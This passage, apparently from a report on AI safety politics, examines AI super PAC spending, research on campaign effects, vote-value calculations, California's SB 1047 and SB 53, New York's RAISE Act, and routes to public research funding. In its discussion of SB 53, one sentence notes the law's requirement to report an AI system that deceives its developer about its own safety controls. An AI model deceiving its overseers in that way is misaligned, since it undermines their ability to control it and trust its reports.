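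But the attack on Bores also hurt Leading the Future. After the primary, OpenAI's staff protested, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. The network's only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Public First may have got more for its money, since Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both won with its help, though neither victory proves that the help was decisive.

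### What experiments show about votes and access

Campaigns spend more in close races and donors prefer likely winners, so comparing spending with election results is a poor way to measure the effect of money. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random which voters hear from a campaign.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them new. Their best estimate was that contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Campaigns sometimes changed minds months before the vote, but the effect had faded by election day. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and another leaflet or visit rarely changes that.

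They did find effects in primaries and in referendums on particular policies, where voters can't simply follow their party. This fits Leading the Future's decision to concentrate on primaries, where it spent $27 million. It also suggests that the money for Bores wasn't necessarily wasted, since he was an unfamiliar candidate running against other Democrats. But most of the 49 experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, so they are weaker evidence about television. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television ads had larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential elections, again probably because voters know less about the candidates.

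The persuasion experiments also leave out turnout. A campaign can gain votes without changing anyone's mind by turning out supporters who would otherwise have stayed home.

Donors may get more access to politicians even if their money wins no votes. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All these local members had given money to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this to only about a third of the offices, chosen at random. The member of Congress or chief of staff attended 12.5% of the time when the office was told the visitors were donors, compared with 2.4% when it was not.

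That is a fivefold difference, although it comes from only about eight meetings in one group and three in the other, and getting a meeting doesn't mean winning a vote. Still, the result suggests that political giving can help a donor who wants legislators to understand AI, even if it doesn't change who wins. She would need to have something worth saying in the meeting, or bring someone who did. Groups can also get meetings without donating, as ControlAI's briefings in Britain show.

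### Putting a price on a vote

In 2010 Carl Shulman, who writes about philanthropy and existential risk, proposed a way to compare political donations with gifts to charity. A donor needs three estimates: what it costs to gain one more vote, how likely one vote is to decide the election, and how much more good the better candidate would do than the rival. Then:

value per dollar = (1 ÷ cost per vote) × chance that one vote decides × value of the difference

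To estimate the cost of gaining a vote, Shulman started with turnout experiments by the political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber. They found that canvassers gained about one vote for every 14 people they spoke to, at $29 a vote. Calls by volunteers cost $38 a vote and commercial calls $90. Shulman thought the real costs were probably higher, because researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments and because some of the extra voters support the other side. He therefore used a range of $50 to $5,000 a vote.

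By one estimate, the chance that one vote decides a close presidential election is about 1 in 25 million. At $50 a vote, changing the result costs the equivalent of $1.25 billion. A charity that saves a life for $3,000 could save about 417,000 people with that money, so electing the better candidate would have to do at least as much good to justify the donation. At $5,000 a vote, it would have to do a hundred times as much good, equal to saving nearly 42 million people.

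The odds are much better in a House primary. Suppose one has 100,000 voters and two leading candidates who are level in the polls. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000 votes, each extra vote has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate would do £400,000 more good a year than her rival, as in the earlier legislator example, and would keep the seat for 20 years, the difference is worth £8 million, or about $10.4 million.

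At $100 a vote, the donor pays the equivalent of $2.5 million for something worth $10.4 million, so her donation does about four times as much good as giving the money to the laboratory. At $1,000 a vote, she pays the equivalent of $25 million for the same thing and should fund the laboratory instead. The case also weakens if her candidate is behind. If the candidate has a 10% chance of winning, each extra vote has only about a 1 in 57,000 chance of deciding the race, and even at $100 a vote she would pay the equivalent of $5.7 million.

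The last of the three estimates is the hardest to make. Nobody knows in 2026 what a new member will do in 2040, and a donor who picks the worse candidate does harm with every vote her money wins. The method also assumes that the other side doesn't respond. One early critic compared political donations to an arms race, in which each side's gifts encourage the other to give more, though both would do better to send the money to charity. Something like this happened in Manhattan, where $8 million against Bores helped to bring in $19 million for him.

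### The case for small gifts to candidates

Even so, political giving may suit small donors better than large ones. *US Citizens*, an essay written before FTX's collapse, argued that donating to candidates who care about existential risk was probably the best option for Americans without the time or expertise to find something better. Big funders could already pay for most promising research groups, so another $3,000 from an ordinary donor added little. But the law sets the same limit on what any donor, however rich, can give a candidate, so campaigns still need thousands of ordinary donors.

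The limit was then $2,900 per election. For 2025 and 2026 it was $3,500, so a donor could give a candidate $7,000 across the primary and the general election, which count separately. The donor could also give $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee and $44,300 a year to a national party committee. Both citizens and permanent residents can give. The Federal Election Commission will adjust the candidate limit for inflation again in early 2027. Britain mainly limits candidates' spending instead. A parliamentary candidate can spend only about £20,000 in the final weeks of the campaign, so an individual donor has much less to pay for in any one constituency.

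Billionaires can avoid the American limit by giving to super PACs, but a candidate can get more out of each dollar. Stations have to offer candidates their lowest advertising rates close to an election, and outside groups may pay up to six times as much, so $3,500 for a campaign could buy as much airtime as $21,000 for a super PAC. Early donations also help convince journalists, volunteers and other donors that a candidate is serious. In the imaginary primary, $3,500 buys 35 votes at $100 each and adds 0.14 percentage points to the candidate's chance of winning. With $10.4 million at stake, that increase is worth about $14,600. If each vote costs $1,000, the increase is worth less than half of what the donor gave.

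The essay's author admitted knowing little about how campaign spending affects results, which is a serious gap in an argument for campaign donations. One reader replied that political scientists had found the effect to be about zero, but withdrew the claim when others asked for a source. The author had just donated the maximum to a candidate, whom another reader identified as Flynn.

The argument also relied partly on the large difference between having nobody in Congress who prioritises these risks and having one person who can introduce a bill. That part is weaker now because Wiener and Rutinel will take their seats in January 2027, so the next donation is more likely to help elect a third or fourth champion than the first. Direct donations can also hurt a candidate politically. Employees of AI companies gave Bores more than $450,000, which took at least 65 donors under the contribution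 limit, and his opponents ran ads about money he had accepted from employees of Palantir, a data company where he used to work.

### When the donor is the candidate

A rich candidate can avoid these limits, because Americans may spend as much as they like on their own campaigns, but most who try it lose. Among candidates for state office from 2000 to 2009 who paid for more than half of their own campaigns, only about 11% won, according to the National Institute on Money in State Politics, a research group. Jennifer Steen found in *Self-Financed Candidates in Congressional Elections* (2006) that a candidate's own money helps her less than money she raises from other people, although it can scare off some rivals.

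These results don't show that wealth makes candidates lose. Self-funded candidates are often weak to begin with, because someone with little support has to pay for her own campaign. Raising money also forces a candidate to meet and persuade people, which she can avoid if she uses her own money. Circumstances matter a lot too. Bloomberg spent heavily from his own fortune and won three terms as mayor of New York, but when he spent about $1 billion on the 2020 presidential primaries, he won only American Samoa. In 2026 the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy lost the race for governor of Ohio.

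This record is discouraging for the people who spent 2026 asking Dustin Moskovitz to run for president. They argue that he has funded AI safety for longer and more generously than any politician, has run large organisations, and wouldn't have to spend his time asking for money. They think that even if he lost, he could collect enough support in a crowded primary to bargain with the eventual nominee, perhaps for a job overseeing AI policy. They also think a petition asking him to run would be an easy way to find out whether anyone was interested.

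Critics reply that having co-founded Facebook would hurt him badly with Democratic voters, that he has shown no gift for campaigning, and that opponents would bring up FTX and his early investment in Anthropic. His supporters point out that he left Facebook in 2008 and has moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. Those facts may satisfy someone who looks into them, but a 30-second attack ad would leave them out.

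The cost is a bigger problem, because a campaign on Bloomberg's scale would use about as much money as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. If Moskovitz had a 1% chance of winning, his presidency would have to do as much good as $100 billion of AI safety grants to justify the spending, unless the campaign's publicity and bargaining power were valuable in themselves. Someone who expects the next president to decide whether humanity survives could still think it worth the money. But running could also make it harder for the groups Moskovitz funds to work with Republicans.

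A smaller campaign would be a better test. Some advocates argued in early 2025 that a presidential race shouldn't be the first attempt to win votes on AI safety, because nobody yet knew which voters cared, which messages worked or whom the public trusted. The 2026 elections have provided some early evidence. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* describes several Democrats who won after campaigning against data centres. But this opposition is mostly about local developments and jobs, so a candidate who wants a treaty on superintelligence can't assume that the same people will vote for one.

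### Whether there is enough time

Wiener took 16 years to get from his first elected office to Congress. Lasher reached Congress 28 years after his first campaign job and ten years after he lost a state senate primary by 294 votes. Bores came close after less than four years in the state assembly, so a quicker route is possible for someone lucky enough to have a seat open at the right time.

Advocates of political work on AI often cite forecasts of an even chance that human-level AI will arrive by the early to mid-2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect it sooner. Suppose there is an even chance that it arrives within seven years, with the same risk every year. A candidate who wins a House seat at the next election, in 2028, has about an 82% chance of taking office before human-level AI arrives. A graduate who follows Wiener's timetable has about a 21% chance. If there is an even chance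 within only three years, the figures fall to about 63% and 2%. These figures assume that both people win, so each must be multiplied by that person's chance of winning.

A politician might still be useful after that, perhaps more so if governments have to decide how to control the systems that companies have built. But anyone who thinks the most important decisions will come in the next few years has a strong reason to work with people already in office, or to help them stay there. In March 2026, a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to support Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina representative who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and she narrowly survived a primary challenge. She already had the seat and the committee work that a new candidate would need years to get.

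## How much one office-holder changes

Scott Wiener and Alex Bores both wrote AI bills as state legislators before they ran for Congress. Wiener wrote two in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stronger one in 2024 and signed the weaker one in 2025. Bores and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, got a bill through the New York legislature, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after they agreed to let her rewrite most of it.

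### Wiener's two bills

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations, and over $100 million of computing power, to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026, it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30% for a later violation.

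Wiener had already softened the bill in response to complaints from industry. Calvin, writing for a group that backed the bill, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped a planned new regulator and the threat of perjury charges, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Bustamante records that the Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

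Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month later. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked experts to recommend a better approach.

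Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The bill requires AI companies with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. They must follow the plan and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and can't punish certain employees for raising concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the bill sets no particular standard for the plans. A company could satisfy much of the law by publishing and following a weak plan.

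SB 53 was stronger a few weeks before it passed. In July the same committee added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030. By September the bill no longer required audits, the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors had lost their whistleblower protection. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener made or accepted these changes while negotiating with the industry. In the final votes, the Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate passed it 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

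### The RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, as Bores introduced it, would have required AI companies to write a safety plan, have an outside body review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire staff who flag risks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the bill lost the outside reviews and the whistleblower protections before the legislature passed it in June 2025. Bores's office said that New York labour law already covered most of the conduct the whistleblower protections addressed. The bill still banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

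A New York governor can sign a bill, veto it, or negotiate "chapter amendments", in which she signs the original and legislators then pass a second bill containing the changes she wants. Hochul has negotiated such amendments to roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). Her opening proposal on the RAISE Act was to replace the whole text with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53.

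Bores and Gounardes won some of it back. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must do so if they reasonably believe one has happened. The sponsors also got a new state office to oversee the law. They lost the release ban and a rule that would have applied the law to companies based on their spending on computing, which could have covered well-funded start-ups and Chinese developers with little revenue. The amendments passed the state senate by 58 votes to 1, and Hochul signed them in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

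| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a model looks too dangerous | No release | Publish the risk assessment | No release | Publish the risk assessment |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
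| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of training compute cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the $1 million limit in either law. That limit is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough that it must give the state a full safety plan.

The leading AI companies have had to follow SB 53 since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect a year later. New York's law will therefore change what these companies do only where it goes further than California's. The faster reports it requires are useful, but the office it creates could matter more in the long run, because it can write more rules on reporting and publication without a new law. The office's effect will depend on who runs it, and Bores won't choose that person.

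### One signature against 78 votes

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which 78 legislators had voted for. An ordinary bill needs 41 votes in California's 80-member Assembly and 21 in its 40-member Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 and 27 votes, so the governor's opposition raised the number needed by 13 in the Assembly and six in the Senate. SB 1047 had enough votes for an override in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. In practice a veto is harder to overcome than the vote thresholds alone would make it, because California's legislators haven't overridden one for over 40 years.

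If a different governor had signed SB 1047, California would have had a ban on releasing dangerous models, yearly audits and much larger fines than under SB 53, all a year earlier. No single legislator's vote made as much difference as the veto. But some legislators may have voted for the bill because they expected a veto, so we can't be sure it would have passed under a more sympathetic governor.

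Newsom also had a lot of influence over the second bill, since he picked the experts whose report Wiener used. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the experts recommended most of what Newsom had vetoed, so it would be unfair to blame them for how much weaker the second bill was.

Governors have much less power over which bills reach them than over whether those bills become law. Newsom could decide the fate of an AI safety bill in September 2024 only because Wiener had introduced it that February and got it through the legislature. An advocate with time for only one meeting should have chosen Wiener if the meeting was in autumn 2023, and Newsom if it was in September 2024.

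### Would someone else have written these laws?

80,000 Hours thinks that another Democrat in Wiener's seat would probably have ignored the issue. But if Wiener had turned down the groups behind SB 53, they would have looked for an author among the other 119 legislators. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) names Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. A replacement sponsor wouldn't have been hard to find by 2025, because Anthropic supported the bill and gave Wiener's office technical help, and Newsom had already said that he wanted some kind of safety law.

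Wiener was probably much harder to replace in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act as descendants of SB 1047, and mentions proposals in other states, including Michigan. Bores and Gounardes were willing to sponsor an AI safety bill, but they had Wiener's to work from. Wiener also introduced a new bill within months of the veto, which a less committed author might not have done.

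Suppose that SB 53 will last five years before Congress replaces it. Without Wiener, suppose there was a 60% chance that somebody else would have passed the same law a year later, and a 40% chance that nobody would have. On these invented numbers, Wiener added an average of:

0.6 × 1 year + 0.4 × 5 years = 2.6 years of SB 53

If a replacement was 90% likely, the figure falls to 1.4 years. Bores probably deserves less credit than Wiener for the same amount of work, because Gounardes could have looked for another partner in the Assembly.

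Newsom can make a similar claim, since he could have vetoed SB 53 as he had vetoed SB 1047, and so can the legislative leaders who let it come to a vote. This overlap isn't a problem for Wiener when he is deciding how to spend his year, but adding up everyone's claims would overstate how much good politicians do as a group, because the total would be far more than one law.

The value of the 2.6 years also depends on how much the law changes what AI companies do. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents SB 53 as making the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. The Secure AI Project told legislators that the bill's demands on large companies were minimal compared with what those companies were already doing. This was a good way to win votes, but it suggests that the law changed little at first. Its main value may come later, if it stops a company from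 dropping a promise under pressure from competitors. SB 53 also requires companies to report an AI system that deceives them about its own safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Wiener's office calls this requirement a world first, and few companies would want to publicise such an incident voluntarily.

### A famous sponsor and no law

Senator Bernie Sanders is far better known than Wiener or Bores. In September 2026 he and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which hasn't become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

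Sanders is in the minority in a Senate where most bills need 60 votes, and President Trump has ordered his officials to fight even the states' much milder AI laws. Wiener's party had a large majority in both chambers of the California legislature. The two men also wanted very different laws. SB 53 passed after Wiener had dropped almost everything that would stop a company from building or releasing a model, while the purpose of the Sanders bill is to stop companies. We can't tell from this how Sanders would have done with a disclosure law, or Wiener with a ban.

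Larger groups of newcomers have had trouble too. The Tea Party Republicans elected in 2010 failed to repeal Obamacare, and the left-wing Democrats known as the Squad failed to pass a Green New Deal. But the repeal came within one vote of passing the Senate in 2017, so a single senator can sometimes decide a major question if 49 others have already taken the same side.

Sanders and Casar's bill may still have some effect. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. Wiener also followed an ambitious bill with a modest one, although his first had passed both chambers.

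### Studies of leaders and legislators

A few case studies can't tell us how much politicians matter in general, partly because we hear more about the ones who achieved something. So researchers have looked for situations in which chance decided who held office.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents after the Second World War. The timing of these deaths had little to do with the economy, so any unusual change in growth afterwards was probably due to the change of leader. Jones and Olken found large effects in autocracies, especially where the ruler faced few constraints, but no detectable effect in democracies.

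Economic growth is a hard test of a leader's influence, because many other things affect it and every democratic leader is already trying to increase it. Leaders differ much more in how much they care about engineered pandemics or superintelligence. Few voters follow these issues, so leaders can also act on their differences more freely, although they still need a legislature to pass their laws.

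David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler studied US House elections from 1946 to 1995 in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004). They compared districts that a Democrat had barely won with districts that a Democrat had barely lost, since luck largely decides such close races. To measure how members voted, they used a liberal campaign group's scores, which run from 0 to 100. The narrowly elected Democrats scored about 48 points higher than the narrowly elected Republicans. Members didn't move towards the centre when they faced a stronger opposing party. Voters could choose which politician to elect, but had little effect on how that politician then voted.

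If members vote as they like on issues that voters do follow, they probably have at least as much freedom on AI. However, the scores cover only about 20 prominent votes a year, and party leaders or lobbyists may influence less prominent votes more. The study also compares Democrats with Republicans, so it doesn't measure how Wiener would differ from another San Francisco Democrat, which is what matters in a safe seat. Voting was also a small part of what Wiener did. Most of his effect came from choosing a subject few of his colleagues would have chosen.

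Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman measure this kind of work in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014). They score each member on how many bills she sponsors and how far each one gets, from introduction through committee and a floor vote to law. Important bills count for more than ceremonial ones, and the average score in each chamber is 1. Committee chairs, majority-party members and longer-serving members score much higher than others. Some of this difference reflects ability rather than position, since capable legislators are more likely to become chairs.

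*The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023), by Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, found that members who attract more cosponsors from the other party get further with their own bills, whether in the majority or the minority. This is encouraging for AI safety, because the parties haven't yet taken fixed positions on it. But a bill that members of both parties will support may be weaker, and Volden and Wiseman's effectiveness scores don't measure whether a law does any good.

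A rougher measure is how many new members get bills passed. Of the 101 representatives who were new to the House in the 2019–2021 Congress, only 14 were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. "Passed" probably means that the bill became law, since the House approves many bills that the Senate never takes up. Some of these bills may have been minor, such as ones naming a post office. But members often get their ideas into larger bills that someone else sponsors, which this count would miss. If a new member gets a law on AI passed, it will probably be in that way.

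### The same person in a different office

Wiener will have less power over legislation in some ways when he moves to Congress in January 2027. He is leaving a 40-member chamber, where he had seniority and his party had a huge majority, to become one of 435 representatives, with no seniority. A federal AI law would apply to the whole country and could do far more than SB 53, but he will be much less able to get one passed.

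Which party has the majority also matters a great deal, because its leaders decide what comes to a vote. In 2016 Senate Republicans refused to hold a hearing for Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court, and kept the seat empty until the next president could fill it. In 2022 Carrick Flynn's supporters hoped he would push through a $65 billion White House plan to prevent pandemics, most of which Congress hadn't funded. One argued that even a chance of success below 1% would justify electing him. But forecasters already gave Republicans an 87% chance of taking the House, which they did, so Flynn would have arrived in the minority. He would also have taken his seat too late to have much say over that year's budget, and would have had no vote in the Senate, where a minority could block the plan.

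When the party's leaders have no strong view on an issue, a committee chair can give a bill a hearing, change it or let it die. The Assembly committee's 2030 audits are an example of this power, but also of how easily others can reverse its effects, since the audits were gone within two months. Jay Obernolte had less power through his AI task force in the House, which let him shape what Republicans thought about AI but couldn't send a bill to the floor.

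Power is much more concentrated in Britain than in the United States. A prime minister with a majority can normally get a bill through the Commons, where MPs depend on her for promotion. No separately elected president or governor can veto the bill, and courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. British ministers run departments and write most of the bills that pass, whereas an American cabinet secretary runs a department but can't introduce a bill or vote in Congress.

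A British backbencher has less power over legislation than Wiener had in California. Wiener could write a bill that the governor didn't want, get it passed, and force him to explain his veto in public. Alex Sobel, who introduced the British bill to ban superintelligence, needs the government's support to get it close to passing. This is why so much of the value of becoming an MP comes from the chance of becoming a minister. Backbenchers sometimes change things indirectly. The Labour MPs who broke away to found the Social Democratic Party in 1981 never came close to forming a government, but they may have helped to push Labour towards the changes that made Tony Blair its leader. Nobody could have estimated the size of that effect in 1981, and it is still hard to estimate.

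British laws are easier to repeal for the same reasons that they are easier to pass. If a prime minister created a strict AI regulator, her successor could abolish it within a year of an election. An American law takes longer to pass, but opponents then need the House, the Senate and usually the president to repeal it. The British system is probably better for someone who expects the most dangerous period to come within the next few years, as long as the prime minister already agrees with that person.

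### Laws that do harm or don't last

The clearest complaint about SB 53 concerns whistleblowers. The San Francisco Public Press found that late amendments limited the new protection to employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious safety incidents. When its reporter asked Wiener about the law in November 2025, he seemed unfamiliar with some of the changes. The law does protect these employees if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, so the newspaper overstates the gap when it concludes that workers who speak up before any harm occurs have no protection. But an engineer on another team might read about the new law, report a danger and then discover that it doesn't apply to her.

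Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, defends the narrower version by arguing that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their trade secrets. A better defense is that SB 53, though it did less good than it might have, didn't leave workers worse off, because California already protected any employee who reported a violation of the law.

A weak law can do harm by becoming the model for others. Hochul used SB 53 to weaken the RAISE Act, a stronger bill. Without SB 53, she would have had no finished text to copy. She might then have accepted more of the bill, or she might have vetoed it. Bores argued that New York had shown states could go further than SB 53, and Illinois has since given his argument some support. Wiener had given up audits, but in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028,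 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Politicians can also turn an issue into a fight between the parties. If voters see AI safety as Bernie Sanders's cause, Republicans who agree with him about the danger may find it harder to say so. There is little sign of this in the states so far. The California Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, with Republican support, and eight senators opposed the final version. But modest bills may be the exception, and no legislature has yet voted on anything as strict as the Sanders ban. A sponsor can reduce the risk of a partisan fight by finding a partner in the other party before introducing a bill, even if she has to give up parts of it.

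Congress could also override the states' laws. In 2025 it considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That December, Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An order can't repeal a state law by itself. New York's sponsors prepared for lawsuits by limiting their law to models developed, deployed or operating in the state.

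If there is a 20% chance each year that Congress or a court will overturn SB 53, it will last five years on average, the figure used earlier. At 50% a year, it would last two years, and Wiener's contribution would drop from 2.6 years to 1.4. His contribution could even be negative if state laws like his led companies to lobby for a weak federal law that replaced them all. But state laws could also make a federal law more likely, because companies with no state laws to worry about would have little reason to accept one. Both effects are plausible, and we won't know which is right until Congress passes something.

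Finally, a politician's priorities can change. 80,000 Hours warns that people who spend years inside a party tend to adopt its priorities and find it harder to ask whether they should be doing something else. It suggests that people who are a little wary of politics may be less prone to this. Outsiders can't easily tell when it has happened. When Wiener gave up the audits and cut the fines, he may have conceded only what was needed to get a law past Newsom, or two years of bargaining may have changed his idea of a good law. He said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53.

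Before bargaining starts, a politician can guard against this by writing down which parts of a bill she won't give up and giving the list to someone who doesn't work for her. Donors drift too, and they don't have opponents who will search their record for broken promises every few years. But a senator who loses interest in AI safety keeps the seat and may keep out someone who still cares, whereas a donor who loses interest can only stop giving.

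## How a politician can direct public money to an AI safety research organisation

In a 2012 online discussion about donations to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), one commenter complained that too few people were talking about large government funding. The commenter wanted the institute and like-minded groups to decide where the money went through a political action committee, instead of leaving the decision to officials. Someone replied that the institute's managers would struggle to use more than about twice its current income, and that government money can come with onerous disclosure rules.

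Some AI safety groups could now use far more than that. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research alone. But the warning about rules still applies, and both commenters missed a bigger difficulty. Under most forms of government research funding, a politician can choose the subject but not who gets the money.

### What the politician gets to choose

The table starts with the routes that give a politician the most control over the recipient.

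| Route | Who picks the recipient | Time until money arrives | Example of the sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial direction (UK) | A minister, against officials' advice | Weeks | £3 million |
| Earmark (US) | A legislator, if the appropriations committee agrees | About a year | $772,700 to $4.2 million |
| Contract | Agency officials | Months | $250,000 |
| Programme funding with report language | Agency officials, on a topic that legislators name | One to two years | $10 million a year |
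| Merit competition | Expert reviewers | Under a year once it opens | Up to £200,000 a project |
| New public institute | The institute's staff | Months, with a prime minister's support | £60 million a year |
| State fund | A state agency or group of universities | Often years | Over $400 million |

An appropriation is a law that lets a government body spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. Most appropriations name an agency or programme and leave its staff to choose the recipients. US legislators can also ask for report language, which is text accompanying the bill that tells an agency what Congress wants it to do. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Guidance Overview* (2026) says that this language can encourage or direct an action but can't direct money to a particular entity. A member could therefore request language asking the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large funder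 of university research, to support work on how people might lose control of AI, but not language telling it to fund Redwood.

The NSF would then probably hold a competition. In 2023 it awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects on safe AI systems, with some of the money coming from Coefficient. Expert reviewers judged the proposals, so a legislator who had fought for the programme would have had no say in who won. An organisation that won could also lose its grant later. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than a thousand NSF grants.

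Contracts suit organisations that can do a specific job for the government. In 2022 the US State Department hired a small company, Gladstone AI, for $250,000 to study the national security risks of advanced AI. Its 2024 report warned that the technology could cause human extinction. Unlike an earmark, a contract can go to a company. But officials choose the contractor, usually after inviting bids, and they are buying something they already want, so a laboratory with an unusual idea of its own would do better with a donor.

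### The rules for earmarks

An earmark is a sum that a legislator writes into a spending law for a named recipient or project. Congress stopped using earmarks in 2011 after a series of scandals. In one of the worst, Representative Randy Cunningham took $2.4 million in bribes, mostly from defence contractors, and went to prison. Congress brought earmarks back for the 2022 fiscal year under stricter rules.

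The table gives the main rules for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. They come from the Office of Rep. Sylvia Garcia's *Community Project Funding Guidance* and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *General Guidance on Fiscal Year 2027 Appropriations Requests*. Discretionary spending is the part of the budget that Congress sets each year.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per member | 20 across all spending bills | 35 for the bill that covers science and commerce |
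| Cap on all earmarks | 0.5% of discretionary spending | 1% of discretionary spending |
| Companies | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Financial interest | None for the member or immediate family | None for the senator or immediate family |
| Publication | Member posts every request online | Senator posts every request online |
| Audit | Government auditors check a sample | Government auditors check a sample |

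These rules have made earmarks much easier to inspect, though they could be easier still. According to its *Tracking the House of Representatives FY2027 Earmark Requests*, the National Taxpayers Union Foundation built its own spreadsheet of House requests because the subcommittees had published separate PDFs in different formats.

The money must also come from an account that accepts earmarks. For AI research, the most obvious one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Neither chamber accepts earmarks for the NSF or for military research. For fiscal 2027, the Senate also stopped accepting them for the Department of Energy (Picon, *Senate makes energy projects ineligible for earmarks*, 2026), whose account had supplied nearly $100 million the year before.

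The NIST account is also closed to nonprofits other than colleges and universities, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Member Community Project Funding Request Guide* (2026). The rule is new, according to the Office of Rep. Friedman's *FY27 CPF Resource Guide* (2026). A year earlier, a housing charity in California got $1,031,000 from the same account for an "Artificial Intelligence Innovation Lab". An independent AI safety laboratory could have requested money then, but now it would need a university to receive the money on its behalf.

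The Senate committee's general rules don't include this restriction, but individual senators can add their own. The *FY2027 Appropriations Handbook* from Sen. Peters' office excludes all nonprofits except publicly funded institutions such as state universities.

### AI projects that have had earmarks

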